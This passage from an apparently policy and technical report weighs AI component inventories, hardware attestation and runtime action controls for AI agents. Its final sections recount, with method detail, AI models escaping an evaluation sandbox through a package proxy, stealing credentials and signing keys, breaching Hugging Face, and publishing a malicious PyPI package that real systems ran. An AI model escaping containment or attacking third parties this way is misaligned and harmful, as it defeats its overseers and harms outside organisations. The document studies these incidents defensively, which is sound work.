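Friedman and Leiserson accept most of this diagnosis but reach a different conclusion about what to do now. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for more than a decade and now also advises industry on supply chains. Leiserson has worked on cybersecurity at the White House and in Congress. According to CyberScoop's *A case for how to shape 'ingredient lists' for AI models*, their June 2026 memo grew out of conversations with congressional aides and Pentagon staff. The memo ends with draft legislative language.

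The memo gives two practical reasons for wanting inventories. Buyers who can see where a model or dataset came from can choose the better-sourced one, which gives producers a reason to improve. And when a component turns out to be malicious or broken, a company with a searchable list can quickly check whether it is affected. The memo's example is a recent supply-chain attack that investigators traced to a single, still anonymous contributor to an open-source project. Nobody could have listed that person as a threat in advance, but afterwards companies needed to know whether they used the software.

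They argue that the obstacle is a lack of agreement on what an AIBOM must contain. Formats exist for recording the information, and governments have high-level goals, but there is no accepted minimum for what to record. Leiserson told ReversingLabs that "we definitely don't agree what we need". If regulators imposed a requirement now, each supplier would have to guess what to include. Some would do too little, others would collect data of no use for managing risk, and customers would receive lists that their tools could not compare. Friedman described the danger to CyberScoop as a "fire, ready, aim" situation. The memo also predicts that suppliers who face immature and conflicting requirements are likely to fight them all instead of helping to write a good one.

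Friedman and Leiserson's criticism of the G7 list follows from this. In 2021 a US agency published minimum elements for an ordinary SBOM, containing only what it judged necessary. The G7 document has a similar title, but its elements are optional, so a customer can't treat it as a baseline. Some of its entries, such as security controls and the properties of a model's inputs and outputs, are so open-ended that two organisations could fill them in differently. Friedman and Leiserson also object that the G7 agencies did not build the list on input from a wide range of software makers, open-source developers and users, the kind of input they credit for the SBOM's progress. Friedman was milder in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, where he said he "liked a lot" of the clusters but found many hard to measure or define across organisations.

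Their own starting list is shorter. For a model it includes the name, version, supplier, original maker and licence, the models it derives from, and an integrity reference. They set aside items without a shared vocabulary, such as a model's intended and inappropriate uses. They keep the origin of training data, although suppliers will often enter it as a known unknown, because they reason that a visible blank in a widely used form, unlike a missing field, puts pressure on suppliers. Known unknowns also include software of unknown provenance and models that an unidentified party has modified.

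To create demand before that list is ready, Friedman and Leiserson borrow a rule from the payment card industry. Companies that handle card data follow a private security standard, and its version 4.0 requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components inside it. The standard does not specify how to track the components or what to record about each one. Extended to AI, such a rule would also cover models and data. A producer would have to know what is in its products, respond to new information about risks, and answer questions about whether a given component or source is present. The defence authorisation act for 2023 set a precedent for such questions by requiring government contractors to certify that they do not use hardware components from three named Chinese companies.

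They acknowledge that the light rule keeps the inventory inside the producer's company, so customers have only the producer's word that it exists and is adequate. Contract law and the penalties for false claims to the government help if the requirement is clear, but a deliberately vague one may not give anyone enough reason to collect the data. They therefore treat the rule as a step toward an AIBOM that customers receive.

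For the later stages, the draft legislative language would give a government official 540 days to finalise minimum elements, with the help of a working group from industry, academia and civil society. The official would have to consider 21 named fields but could choose others, because the memo advises against fixing the fields in statute. Within a further 180 days, the relevant purchasing or other regulation would have to require an AIBOM that meets the new minimum, so the obligation would begin about two years after enactment. All 21 fields concern models and datasets. The SBOM that must accompany every AIBOM would cover the software that connects an agent to its tools.

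A separate contract clause could apply sooner. It would require a contractor to keep an inventory of all components "incorporated into or configured as part of" an AI system, including tools and services. For the invoice agent, this inventory would probably list the same three components as one drawn up at installation and omit the PDF package.

Friedman and Leiserson accept that limit for now because they consider runtime methods too immature to impose on every system. That leaves room for an earlier duty on some systems, such as agents that move money. They also see an advantage in starting with documents, because anyone can easily check whether an inventory exists and is well formed, and omitting a component of the product from the list can by itself be a breach of contract.

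Sajeeb Lohani of the security company Bugcrowd also supports an inventory, but in Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* he prefers to list AI dependencies in ordinary SBOMs rather than in a separate document. His position differs little from Friedman and Leiserson's, since they insist that any AIBOM include an SBOM.

A bigger concern is that customers may not act on the lists. Friedman told CyberScoop that an "SBOM will not pick up your dry cleaning", and according to the memo, the data do not by themselves improve a customer's security. They let customers respond faster, but only if those customers have the staff and tools to do so. With agents, even a quick response may come too late. The malicious package in the Nx case was little more than an hour old when it ran, so an inventory could have helped the project find the affected machines but not keep the package off them. *Agentic AI and the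 Software Supply Chain* classes SBOM generators as necessary but no longer sufficient for agents. The case for starting with inventories therefore depends on people using them and on the first stage leading to the later ones.

### Leave assurance to each buyer

Some opponents of a component rule doubt that one standard of proof suits every use of an agent. In January 2026 the White House budget office took this view of federal software purchasing in memorandum M-26-05, which lets each agency decide what assurance to seek based on its own assessment of risk. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. A firm whose agent summarises public news may need no evidence about its components, while a bank may want hardware attestation from every service its agent can reach. Buyers know their own circumstances better than a legislature writing a general rule.

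Otsuka and colleagues make the best argument against uniform strictness, although they write about credentials for agents, not components. Large companies have the staff and systems to issue, renew and revoke credentials, but open-source projects, hobbyists and small organisations often do not. A system that refuses every agent without proper credentials therefore sorts agents by the resources behind them, which are a poor guide to trustworthiness. People whose useful agents fail the check may move to unofficial channels, where nobody logs or supervises the agents. Otsuka and colleagues call for tiers of enforcement that match the risk.

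The same could happen with components. A volunteer who maintains an excellent PDF reader but has never set up signing would fail the mandate, while a careless company with a good build system would pass. If the invoice agent kept stopping because a component was unsigned, an employee might well upload the supplier's invoices to another service that didn't require signatures.

If regulators leave the decision to buyers, each buyer need not make it alone. The payment card standard is a private rule, but companies that want to handle card data have to take it seriously. Insurers, large customers and certification schemes could put similar pressure on people who run agents. Vuksan complains that one such scheme, AIUC-1, requires too little. Its defenders could reply that buyers are free to ask for more.

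The argument depends on buyers being able to judge their own risk, and there is some evidence that they overrate this ability. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern AI agents, yet on average actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of the agents they had deployed. Buyers also need information that sellers may not volunteer. Someone who favours this approach could consistently support a disclosure rule, and would then disagree with Friedman and Leiserson mostly about how much to standardise.

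### Regulate actions instead of parts

Another objection to the component mandate is that it regulates the wrong thing. Otsuka and colleagues argue that provenance can establish where an agent came from and how it was built, but not why it acts as it does. In their example, an agent running in protected hardware absorbs a planted instruction and starts copying out sensitive data. The hardware correctly reports that the approved code is running, and the agent's proof of authorisation is valid. Both checks work as designed, but neither covers the agent's purpose.

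The alternative is to control what the agent does, whatever the state of its components. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe how this can work, from a system that their company, Aurite AI, is running in a small number of private pilots. If the invoice agent used it, a payment would go through these steps:

1. When the agent starts, a helper program beside it obtains a short-lived credential, based on properties of the running software that the agent cannot choose for itself.
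2. The model decides to pay the supplier and fills in the amount and the account number.
3. Before anything happens, the agent's program sends the proposed action to a separate service, the mediator, and presents the credential.
4. The mediator compares the action with the firm's policy and checks whether anyone has switched the agent off. It refuses any kind of action that the policy does not define, and records the attempt so that the firm can decide whether to add it.
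5. The agent proceeds only if the mediator agrees. The decision goes into a signed, hash-linked log that the firm can verify without Aurite's help.

The policy applies to the details of an action as well as its type. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a network rule allowing an agent to reach a payments service does not limit which payments it makes. The firm's policy could hold any payment to an account number different from the one on file until someone telephones the supplier. That would interrupt the fraud described earlier, in which every component passes its attestation, as well as false payments caused by a doctored PDF package, a mistake by the model, or some causes that nobody has thought of yet.

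Limits on access follow the same principle. In a ReversingLabs article, Jeff Williams of Contrast Security, another security vendor, recommends giving agents the least privilege their task requires and strictly checking their tool use against policy. Nesbitt applies the idea to installation. A compiler needs to write its output but does not need the developer's cloud credentials, so permission to build a package should not include access to them. Under those limits, a malicious package could still spoil the build but could not steal the credentials and spread the attack.

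Liability would be the easiest form of regulation for a legislature to administer. A firm liable for its agent's wrongful payments would have reason to choose components carefully, and no regulator would need to list them. But Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. No deployed protocol can prove which person authorised the final action when one agent hands work to another, which hands it to a third. Liability would therefore need reliable logs, and probably new law.

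Oswal and Cadeddu reject the idea that controlling an agent's actions makes it unnecessary to check its parts. They include an agent's composition among their five essential questions, although their control system does not yet check it. They note that every step above would run the same way if someone had replaced one of the agent's dependencies the day before. The log would then accurately record a compromised agent making permitted requests. For instance, a doctored PDF package could return a slightly inflated amount for an invoice from a familiar account, and a policy about account numbers would let it through. They also observe that conventional supply-chain tools miss edits to a tool's description, which change neither the code nor the version number.

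Vuksan's objection goes further, because the software that restricts an agent is also made of components, and the restrictions may fail at any component that no one has examined. In the OpenAI incident he cites, the models got out through a flaw in a package proxy, a program that operators had placed inside the boundary so that the models could install what they needed.

Controls on actions also add overhead. Each action waits for a network call, a policy decision and a write to the log, and every agent needs the helper program. If the mediator goes down, every agent it governs has to stop, because a control that lets everything through during an outage is of little use. Connecting the first agent takes several times as much code as running it uncontrolled, although later agents can reuse most of it. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that simpler checks are enough for an agent with a small, fixed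 set of actions and no outsiders to convince. They also report that one of their own verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while its status read as ready, much like the skipped rule in the Nx case. A regulator who required either kind of check would have to test whether it ran. Oswal and Cadeddu offer no measured outcomes, so the argument that controlling actions prevents harm currently rests on the design.

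### Where they disagree

Supporters of the three positions disagree on four questions of fact, and much of the argument over a mandate would narrow if they agreed on the answers.

1. Can a program check every component while the agent works? Supporters of a mandate need this to be possible for hosted models and closed services, where outsiders cannot see the code, as well as for downloaded packages. Friedman and Leiserson think the methods are not ready for universal use. If they work only for packages and some servers, a narrower duty might still be worth having, but it would no longer cover everything that influences an agent.

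2. Would the checks have prevented the harm that agents have already done? Vuksan is right that many incidents passed through a registry or a package. That alone does not show that attestation would have stopped them. The case for regulating actions is strongest if most of the harm came from agents misusing genuine software.

3. What did earlier mandates achieve? Governments have required or encouraged SBOMs and self-attestation forms for years. If buyers used them to find and fix problems, that favours starting with inventories. If the documents mostly went unread, opponents will take it as a reason to avoid another mandate, while supporters of verification can reply that a check which blocks a call does not depend on anyone reading it.

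4. What would a mandate cost, and who would pay? The burden could fall on operators, on the companies that supply components, or on volunteers who maintain free packages and have no contract with the people using them. Those who would leave assurance to buyers expect the cost to drive out small and open-source suppliers. For supporters, it matters whether shared services, such as build platforms that sign packages automatically, can make compliance cheap enough for a volunteer. Anyone who prefers controls on actions has to count their cost too, since mediators, helper programs and outages also take money and time.

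## Can every component be checked while an agent runs?

A program can check some of an agent's components in well under a millisecond while the agent runs, but not all of them. Attestation compares a component with a record of what it should be, and someone has to make that record first. The publisher of the invoice agent's mail server can make one for every release, but nobody can make one for the supplier's web page, because its content may change at any time for legitimate reasons.

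### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose the firm rents the mail server from another company, which runs it in a cloud data centre. The firm wants evidence that the machine is running the published version of the server. The usual method has four steps, as Sokolov explains in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026).

1. The machine measures its own software. It hashes each piece just before loading it, from the firmware up to the mail server. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module mixes each hash into a register, which software can add to but cannot overwrite:

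   new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece)

   The final value depends on every piece and on the order in which the machine loaded them.

2. The chip signs the result. The agent's program sends a random number that it has never used before, and the chip signs the register value together with that number, using a key that stays inside the chip. Without the random number, the mail company could replay an answer recorded before someone tampered with the machine.

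3. A verifier compares the signed value with a reference value, the one a correctly configured machine would produce. It also checks the signature, the random number and the manufacturer's certificate for the chip.

4. The agent's program receives the verifier's result and makes the call or refuses it, according to the firm's policy.

In Sokolov's scheme, a machine is "attested" if fresh evidence matches the reference value, "contested" if the evidence is genuine but the values differ, and "expired" if the evidence is out of date. The component mandate would block the call unless the machine was attested. A contested result can mean that an intruder altered the machine or that the mail company installed a security patch before anyone published the new reference value. If reference values lag behind patches, the mandate will block calls to the companies that patch fastest.

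The register also records only what the machine loaded. An intruder who takes over the mail server through a bug after start-up may leave the register's value unchanged, so a fresh signature from the chip would still match.

### Measuring only what has changed

Repeating all of this for each of the invoice agent's nine calls would be slow, mainly because a model's weights are a very large file to hash. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Omega that avoids most of the repetition. Omega runs a group of agents and their model inside a confidential virtual machine, which is a section of a cloud server. The processor encrypts this section's memory so that even the cloud company cannot read it. A confidential graphics processor protects the model's computations in a similar way.

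Omega checks the parts that rarely change separately from the parts that change with each task. At start-up, the processor measures a small monitoring program, which loads the rest of the system and continues only if each layer matches a stored reference value. A new user then sends a random number and receives a signed report on the machine and the graphics processor, along with a public key from which the two sides derive a shared encryption key. Each user does this once. When an agent first runs, Omega hashes its code, model and policy and stores the hashes. After that, each task needs new hashes only for the user's request, the user's policy and the result. Omega combines these with the stored hashes in a short report that shows the user which agent and model produced the answer. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

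A proof in Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, shows that a report which passes verification must come from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the processor's attestation works, and Omega is not designed to resist physical attacks or an attacker who compromises a component after it has passed its check.

Omega's prototype lacks the hardware feature that the design relies on to wall agents off from the monitoring software, and Bodea and colleagues tested it without the layer-by-layer checks at start-up. Omega's list of defences includes attestation of tools and their servers, but the protocol as they describe it measures only the platform, the agent's code, the models and the user's input, not tool servers on other companies' machines. For the invoice agent, Omega could cover the program and an open model that the firm loads itself, but the payment service and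 the rented mail server would need their own hardware that supports attestation.

### Checks at the call and between agents

A remote server can change between the check and the call. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to update a support ticket. After the agent logs in, the provider might roll the server back to a version with a known flaw or start forwarding requests through another machine. In either case, the agent's login and any attestation result from the start of the session stay valid.

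Under Ding and colleagues' design, a riskier call triggers a new check of the machine. If the machine passes, a separate service issues a short-lived permit for that call. The permit names the machine, the tool, the object the tool may act on and the limits on the parameters. A gate in front of the tool checks the permit before any of the tool's code runs. In the invoice example, the permit might allow one payment below a stated sum to one account, and only on the machine that had just passed. A low-risk request to read something may skip this process if both sides' policies allow it, so the design does not attest every call. When the system is unsure how risky a call is, it may treat the call as riskier but not as less risky.

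The tests compared the complete design with ordinary login, attestation at connection and two partial versions of the design. Each weaker arrangement let some attacks through, while the complete design blocked every type of attack tested and let all the legitimate tasks finish. The main experiments used simulated logins and simulated machine evidence. The design assumes that calls can reach the tool only through the gate. It doesn't address prompt injection or dependencies that a provider neither declares nor routes through the gate.

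A component can also be another agent. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested what happens when agents from different organisations work together, using a simulation of eight organisations with agents for admissions, financial aid and similar offices. Just before an agent's model runs, ATI compares the identity of the model, one fixed tool and a hash of the agent's standing instructions with the approved versions.

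The researchers ran each type of attack on the simulation up to 75 times. Without ATI, nothing stopped them from secretly replacing the model, because the substitute did the work, but ATI refused every attempt. It also raised the share of attacks stopped from about 80% to 100% when they replaced a search tool with a poisoned one, and from 27% to 100% when they rewrote the agent's instructions. The agents ran on small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, which affects how often an agent refuses an attack unaided but not whether two identifiers match. The checks did not make prompt injection through the data an agent reads any harder, and about half of those attacks succeeded.

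ATI makes these checks once, when a request first enters the group of organisations. If the first agent passes the job to an agent in another office or organisation, ATI doesn't check the second agent's model or instructions, although ATI's rules on tool calls still apply. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment would attest the receiving agent at every hand-over. The evidence also comes from the computer that runs the agent and is not backed by hardware, so an intruder who controlled that computer could report whatever values would pass the check. And because ATI checks a tool by its module and function name, an edited tool that kept both might pass.

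Agents' action logs have the same weakness, because the software that writes and signs a log is often the software under suspicion. Sokolov addresses this by tying each log entry to evidence from a chip. When the agent finishes an action, its program hashes the recorded outcome, combines the hash with a fresh random number from the verifier, and has the chip sign the combination along with its register values, one of which is a measurement of the model.

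In Sokolov's experiment, the verifier accepted a correct record, marked a changed model measurement as contested and an old signature as expired, and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine signature. The experiment used a software imitation of the chip, a synthetic log, and a placeholder for the model's hash, so it shows that the steps work together but provides no evidence from real hardware.

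### From fixed code to live data

How difficult a component is to check depends mostly on where its reference value would come from.

Fixed code is the easiest component to check. If the firm approves version 4.2 of the PDF package, it can record the hash and compare it each time the agent loads the file. Code on someone else's machine is harder to check because the evidence has to pass through a chip, a certificate and a verifier, but the publisher can still supply the reference value.

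Tools that the operator knows before the session starts are slightly harder to check, because their descriptions matter as well as their code. A server can change its tool definitions after the user has approved them, and *ChainWatch* (2026), a study of multi-step attacks on agents, reports that the Model Context Protocol gives the agent's program no built-in way to detect the change. The operator can close that gap by hashing the approved descriptions and comparing the hashes each time the server lists its tools. This method is much like Zhou's certificate and has the same limit for closed services.

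Tools that the agent finds during a task are even harder to check. When the invoice agent first downloads the PDF package, the registry may have a valid provenance record, which the agent's program can verify quickly. But the firm has never decided whether to trust this publisher, and checking a signature can't settle that. Unless someone has already set a rule, such as accepting any package from certain publishers, the agent has to wait for a person to decide.

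Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) show in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* that software can at least record components that load late. Their system takes an inventory when a job starts, another once the job has loaded its dependencies and a third just before it writes its output, then merges the three. A monitoring program watches for modules that load in between. When they switched the monitor off, the inventories missed the dependencies that loaded late. The complete system used about 4% of the processor's time.

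The tests covered data-analysis jobs in secure research environments, not agents choosing their own tools. The system also does not yet stop a job when a component has a known vulnerability. (The paper uses "MCP" for one of its own programs, not for the Model Context Protocol.) For the invoice agent, the PDF package would appear in the second or third inventory, possibly after the package had run. Investigators would want that record, but it would not satisfy the component mandate.

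A model behind a provider's interface is even harder to check, because the customer sees only the text it returns. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a provider could save money by serving a smaller model, storing the weights at lower precision, shortening the text the model reads, reducing its reasoning or returning a stored answer to a similar question. If the provider does this only occasionally, the customer cannot detect it from the text alone.

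Hardware can help if the provider cooperates. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes protected hardware that hashes a model's weights once at start-up and reuses that hash in the evidence for every answer. The customer still needs confirmation that the hash belongs to the advertised model, which only the provider or an auditor with access to the weights can give. *FlashProve-Next* instead proposes a mathematical proof that nearly all of the computation behind an answer matched a configuration the provider had committed to. The proof would have to hide the weights and the model's structure, and it would have to cover the system that actually serves customers, including all its speed optimizations, rather than a simplified copy built for the proof.

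Outsiders can also test a model by its answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the spread of a service's short answers with that of a copy the auditor trusts, such as the developer's own service, using at most a few hundred words of output per audit. This could expose a reseller that had substituted a cheaper model. It cannot expose a substitution in the developer's own service, because the auditor has no more trustworthy copy to compare it with. A dishonest reseller might also recognise published test questions and send only those to the real model.

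Live data has no reference value, because there is no approved version to compare it with. A program can confirm which domain the supplier's page came from, and it can hash the text so that an investigator can later check what the agent read. It cannot match a new invoice to an approved hash, because the firm would have to have seen the invoice already. If "component" includes data sources, the component mandate could require proof of where the data came from, but any stricter requirement would stop the agent from reading anything new.

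### Fixing the tools in advance

A narrower rule would require the operator to list an agent's tools before each session, attest everything on the list and refuse everything else. The operator would then make the hardest decisions about trust before the task began. It would review the mail server, the payment service and a PDF reader once, for example, and while the agent worked, its program would only have to confirm that nothing on the list had changed.

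Limiting an agent to a list of approved components for each session would take away some of its ability to deal with the unexpected. If a supplier sent an invoice in a format that the listed PDF reader couldn't open, the agent would have to stop and ask instead of finding another package, as it would today. The loss would be small for an agent that pays similar invoices every week but serious for a programming agent, which may need to install packages all day and cannot name them in advance. An operator could make the list long enough to cover most surprises, but then somebody would have to review every entry, and an attacker who controlled the agent would have more tools to misuse. A company could also let the agent install anything from a private collection of vetted packages, which is less restrictive than a list for each session but takes more work to maintain.

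Oswal and Cadeddu give two reasons to expect trouble with lists. First, an agent may exist for only one task, so a registration step that needs a person will either delay the work or push people to run the agent outside the controls. Second, a model chooses the agent's actions, so nobody can list them by reading the code, as they could for an ordinary program. Oswal and Cadeddu's mediator refuses and records undefined actions. Operators could do the same with unlisted tools and use the records to extend the list. An agent tends to retry after a refusal, so Oswal and Cadeddu keep one entry for each kind of attempt to prevent an agent stuck in a loop from filling the table.

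A list can also be too exact. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), which compared ways of controlling what agents may run, found that strict permissions derived from a reference version of a task can block legitimate differences in how an agent fills in a tool's parameters. A rule could avoid this by specifying which tools an agent may use and leaving the details of each call to the operator's policy.

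### Attesting actions

When no reference value exists for a component, a program can still compare the agent's behaviour with declared limits. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe AEGIS, a system they built to do this in supercomputing centres, where many researchers' jobs share storage and machines. They were concerned about agents that have valid credentials but follow an attacker's instructions. Such an agent passes every identity check and can hide stolen data in its normal encrypted traffic to the model.

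AEGIS follows much the same steps as remote attestation, but its evidence describes actions:

1. Before the job starts, the user or a template sets out which files the agent may read, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. AEGIS signs this profile and ties it to the job.
2. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's file accesses, network connections and program launches, and signs a bundle of these records every second.
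3. A central verifier compares each bundle with the profile. It also compares agents with one another, so that it notices if one writes a file that another soon reads.
4. If the agent has broken a limit, AEGIS slows the job, cuts off its access to storage, suspends it or ends it, depending on how serious the breach is.

Li and colleagues staged four attacks: instructions planted in a shared data file, instructions in a temporary folder shared with another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each one in all three trials, typically half a second after the attack began. It raised no false alarms over 42 actions in six ordinary workflows, which is a small sample.

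The compromised tool is the case closest to what a mandate to attest every component would cover. On the test machine, AEGIS detected the tool without a hash because it read sensitive files and sent data out. In a separate simulation, however, AEGIS detected the crafted attack through a tool only when an optional layer that searches for known patterns of malicious text was switched on.

AEGIS limits harm after the first forbidden step but does not prevent that step. Before it responded, the agent had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, enough for a password. Shortening the interval between bundles from one second to a tenth of a second cut detection time to about 50 milliseconds and raised the verifier's processor use roughly elevenfold, though only to 0.44%. A payment takes a single action, so the invoice agent would need a decision before it pays, as in Oswal and Cadeddu's mediator. AEGIS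 also depends on the quality of the profile, since an agent can do anything the profile fails to restrict. Even within its limits, an agent can do harm by combining genuine tools.

### Delay, privacy and keys

Signatures add very little delay. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) describes a method of signing each tool call that added no more than 0.1 milliseconds, while a mid-sized model typically took 300 to 800 milliseconds to answer. Hashing large files and collecting evidence from hardware take much longer.

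| Check | Added time | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Husain: identity, configuration and one tool call | About 0.17 milliseconds | One laptop, with no network between the organisations |
| Bodea and colleagues: the user's request and the result | About 200 milliseconds | One server with a confidential graphics processor |
| Bodea and colleagues: the agent's code | 1.6 seconds | The same server |
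| Bodea and colleagues: the platform | 8.3 seconds | The same server |
| Bodea and colleagues: the model | 15.6 seconds | The same server |
| Ding and colleagues: a new check of the machine for riskier calls | 25.7% more time at the slow end (the 95th percentile) | Local simulation |

A check like Nguyen and Husain's at each of the invoice agent's nine calls would take under two milliseconds in total. Omega's first run would add about 25 seconds. Later tasks could reuse most of that work, but an agent that starts on a new machine for every task would have to repeat it. Protected hardware is also somewhat slower. Excluding measurement time, each step of an agent's work in Omega took on average 7% longer than in an ordinary virtual machine and 36% longer than in a container, a lighter form of isolation. *Trusted Model Environment* reduces the overhead by covering a whole batch of records with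 one hardware signature.

These figures leave out the slowest cases. Nguyen and Husain did not test heavy traffic or thousands of agents, and their timings don't include a round trip to a distant verifier. An agent that encounters an unknown tool may also have to wait for an employee to review the tool, which could take hours.

Evidence also reveals information about whoever supplies it. An exact list of a company's software versions helps an attacker choose a weakness to exploit. Radanliev and colleagues therefore show ordinary reviewers a shortened list and require a second person's approval to open the full one. Nguyen and Husain warn that certificates and logs can expose which organisations work together and how they communicate, and their prototype does little to prevent this beyond storing hashes of a tool call's contents instead of the text. In Ding and colleagues' design, the raw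 evidence can stay with the provider and the verifier, and everyone else receives a signed verdict. Regulators could adopt that arrangement in a mandate, but customers would then have to trust the verifier.

The arrangements also differ in whose keys everyone has to trust. Omega relies on AMD and Nvidia, which make the chips and vouch for them. Sokolov accepts that hardware attestation still requires trust, which shifts to the chip maker and the verifier. If a law accepted only hardware evidence, a few manufacturers would in effect decide which machines could host an agent's components.

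Nguyen and Husain avoid a central authority by having each organisation issue certificates for its own agents and exchange public keys with its partners. A thief who stole one organisation's issuing key could forge credentials for that organisation's agents but not for anyone else's. ATI cannot detect the theft by itself, and every partner has to be told that a certificate is no longer valid. Nguyen and Husain did not measure how long recovery would take. A small firm using the invoice agent might have to track revoked certificates from its mail company, payment service and every publisher on its list, or pay someone else to do so.

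### Draft standards and the strength of signatures

Regulators often write rules that refer to technical standards, but the standards for this kind of evidence are unfinished. Much of the work on them happens at the IETF, where anyone can submit an internet draft and a working group may then adopt it and revise it for years. Even an adopted draft can change or lapse. A draft on attestation for AI agents is therefore a proposal and doesn't show that the IETF has agreed on a method.

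Sokolov found that, as of mid-2026, some attestation specifications were finished and others were still drafts. The RATS architecture behind the four steps above is finished, but the IETF published it as an informational document, not a standard. The Entity Attestation Token, the format for carrying evidence, became a proposed standard in 2025. The vocabulary and format for the verifier's verdict were still drafts, and Nguyen and Husain's identity tokens also follow two drafts. A regulator could already name a format for the evidence, but there was no agreed format for the verdict, and *When Agents Handle Secrets* found no standard bundle of evidence for agents. If a statute cited one of the drafts, companies might build to a version that the IETF later changed.

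All of these designs also depend on strong cryptography, which Bodea and colleagues list among Omega's assumptions. If a widely used signature method turned out to have a mathematical weakness, an attacker who could exploit it could forge a publisher's signature, and the agent's program would accept a doctored component as genuine. The attacker might also rewrite an old log and sign it again.

Some checks would be less exposed. If a firm computes its own hash of the PDF package when approving it, it can later recognise the same file without a signature, as long as the hash function is sound and the hash is stored safely.

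Software publishers can move to new signature methods with an update and new keys. Chips are harder to change because manufacturers build some of the signing keys and methods into the hardware, so changing how hardware evidence is signed may require new firmware or new machines. A mandate that named today's signature algorithms could eventually require a weak one. A safer mandate would refer to NIST's current list of approved methods and require operators to be able to replace a method once NIST withdraws it.

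## Would attestation have stopped the known incidents?

A program can check packages and known tools cheaply while an agent works, but that is only worth requiring if the checks would prevent harm. Several companies and researchers have now published detailed accounts of incidents involving agents, and the same three questions apply to each:

1. Was a component false or altered, so that it was not what its name or its publisher's records suggested?
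2. Would a check at the moment of use have revealed this?
3. Would the result have blocked the harm?

A component mandate covering every website and online service would have stopped several of these intrusions, because it blocks calls that lack evidence and the targets had no attestations. It would also have stopped most ordinary browsing. Checking only software, models and tools is a fairer test, because people could still use an agent that ran those checks.

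### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. They got packages through JFrog's Artifactory, a program that fetches packages from public registries and stores copies. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, starting on 8 July agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they looked for material to help solve their test tasks.

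OpenAI's models expected to find it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. They collected login credentials that users had left exposed online and used them together with flaws in the site's systems. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of the programs that process datasets for the site, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to a cluster of its machines. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

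Every component on the escape route was genuine, so attestation checks would have passed and the agents would still have escaped. Artifactory's hash would have matched JFrog's release, because the flaw was in the code JFrog shipped. JFrog has since fixed the flaw (Fortune, 2026). The exposed credentials were also real. The file inspection that Vuksan recommends would probably not have contained the agents either, because they escaped by attacking the proxy itself.

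The mandate fits another part of the incident much better. Starting on 9 July, an agent exploited a different flaw to make Artifactory store a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) under the name of a trusted one. The substitute came from an outside account that the agents controlled. If one of OpenAI's machines had requested the trusted image, it could have received and run the agents' version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine ran the image. The substitution played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

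In this incident, a component actually was fake, and a hash comparison would have revealed it if the expected hash had come from somewhere other than Artifactory. A machine that fetched both the image and its hash from Artifactory would have received a matching pair. A signature from the image's maker would also have worked if the machine already had the maker's public key.

The agents attacked signatures as well. In June one of them sent Artifactory an administrator token with an invalid signature, and Artifactory returned a new administrator token with a valid one. In July agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign such tokens. Days later, agents running another model found leftover key material and used it to make a new administrator token. These keys controlled access to Artifactory and did not certify where packages came from. But a mandate would also rely on signatures and software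 to verify them, and a verifier with a similar fault would accept forged attestations.

In the key theft on 13 July, the agents got Artifactory to fetch a Ruby package, and Artifactory processed some of its contents before verifying that this was safe. To cover this case, a law that required checks "before use" would have to count unpacking a file as use.

A warning doesn't block anything unless somebody acts on it. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a security evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory to communicate, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. If a failed attestation had only raised an alert, the staff might have treated it the same way.

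The agents also came close to producing a compromised component with valid provenance. On 13 July they changed a private Hugging Face source repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which set off an automated workflow. The change was never merged or released. If it had been, Hugging Face's own build system might have compiled the agents' code and issued a valid provenance record for it. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets, container images or published packages, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*.

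### Anthropic's four test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, and in August the company found a fourth, from January. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration.

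The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5 and the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python software. During the exercise, Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's new developers to install a package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name so that the company's systems would install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It tried and failed to pay for a phone number to register an email address, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

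The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to look for malware. Mythos 5 obtained the scanner's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems.

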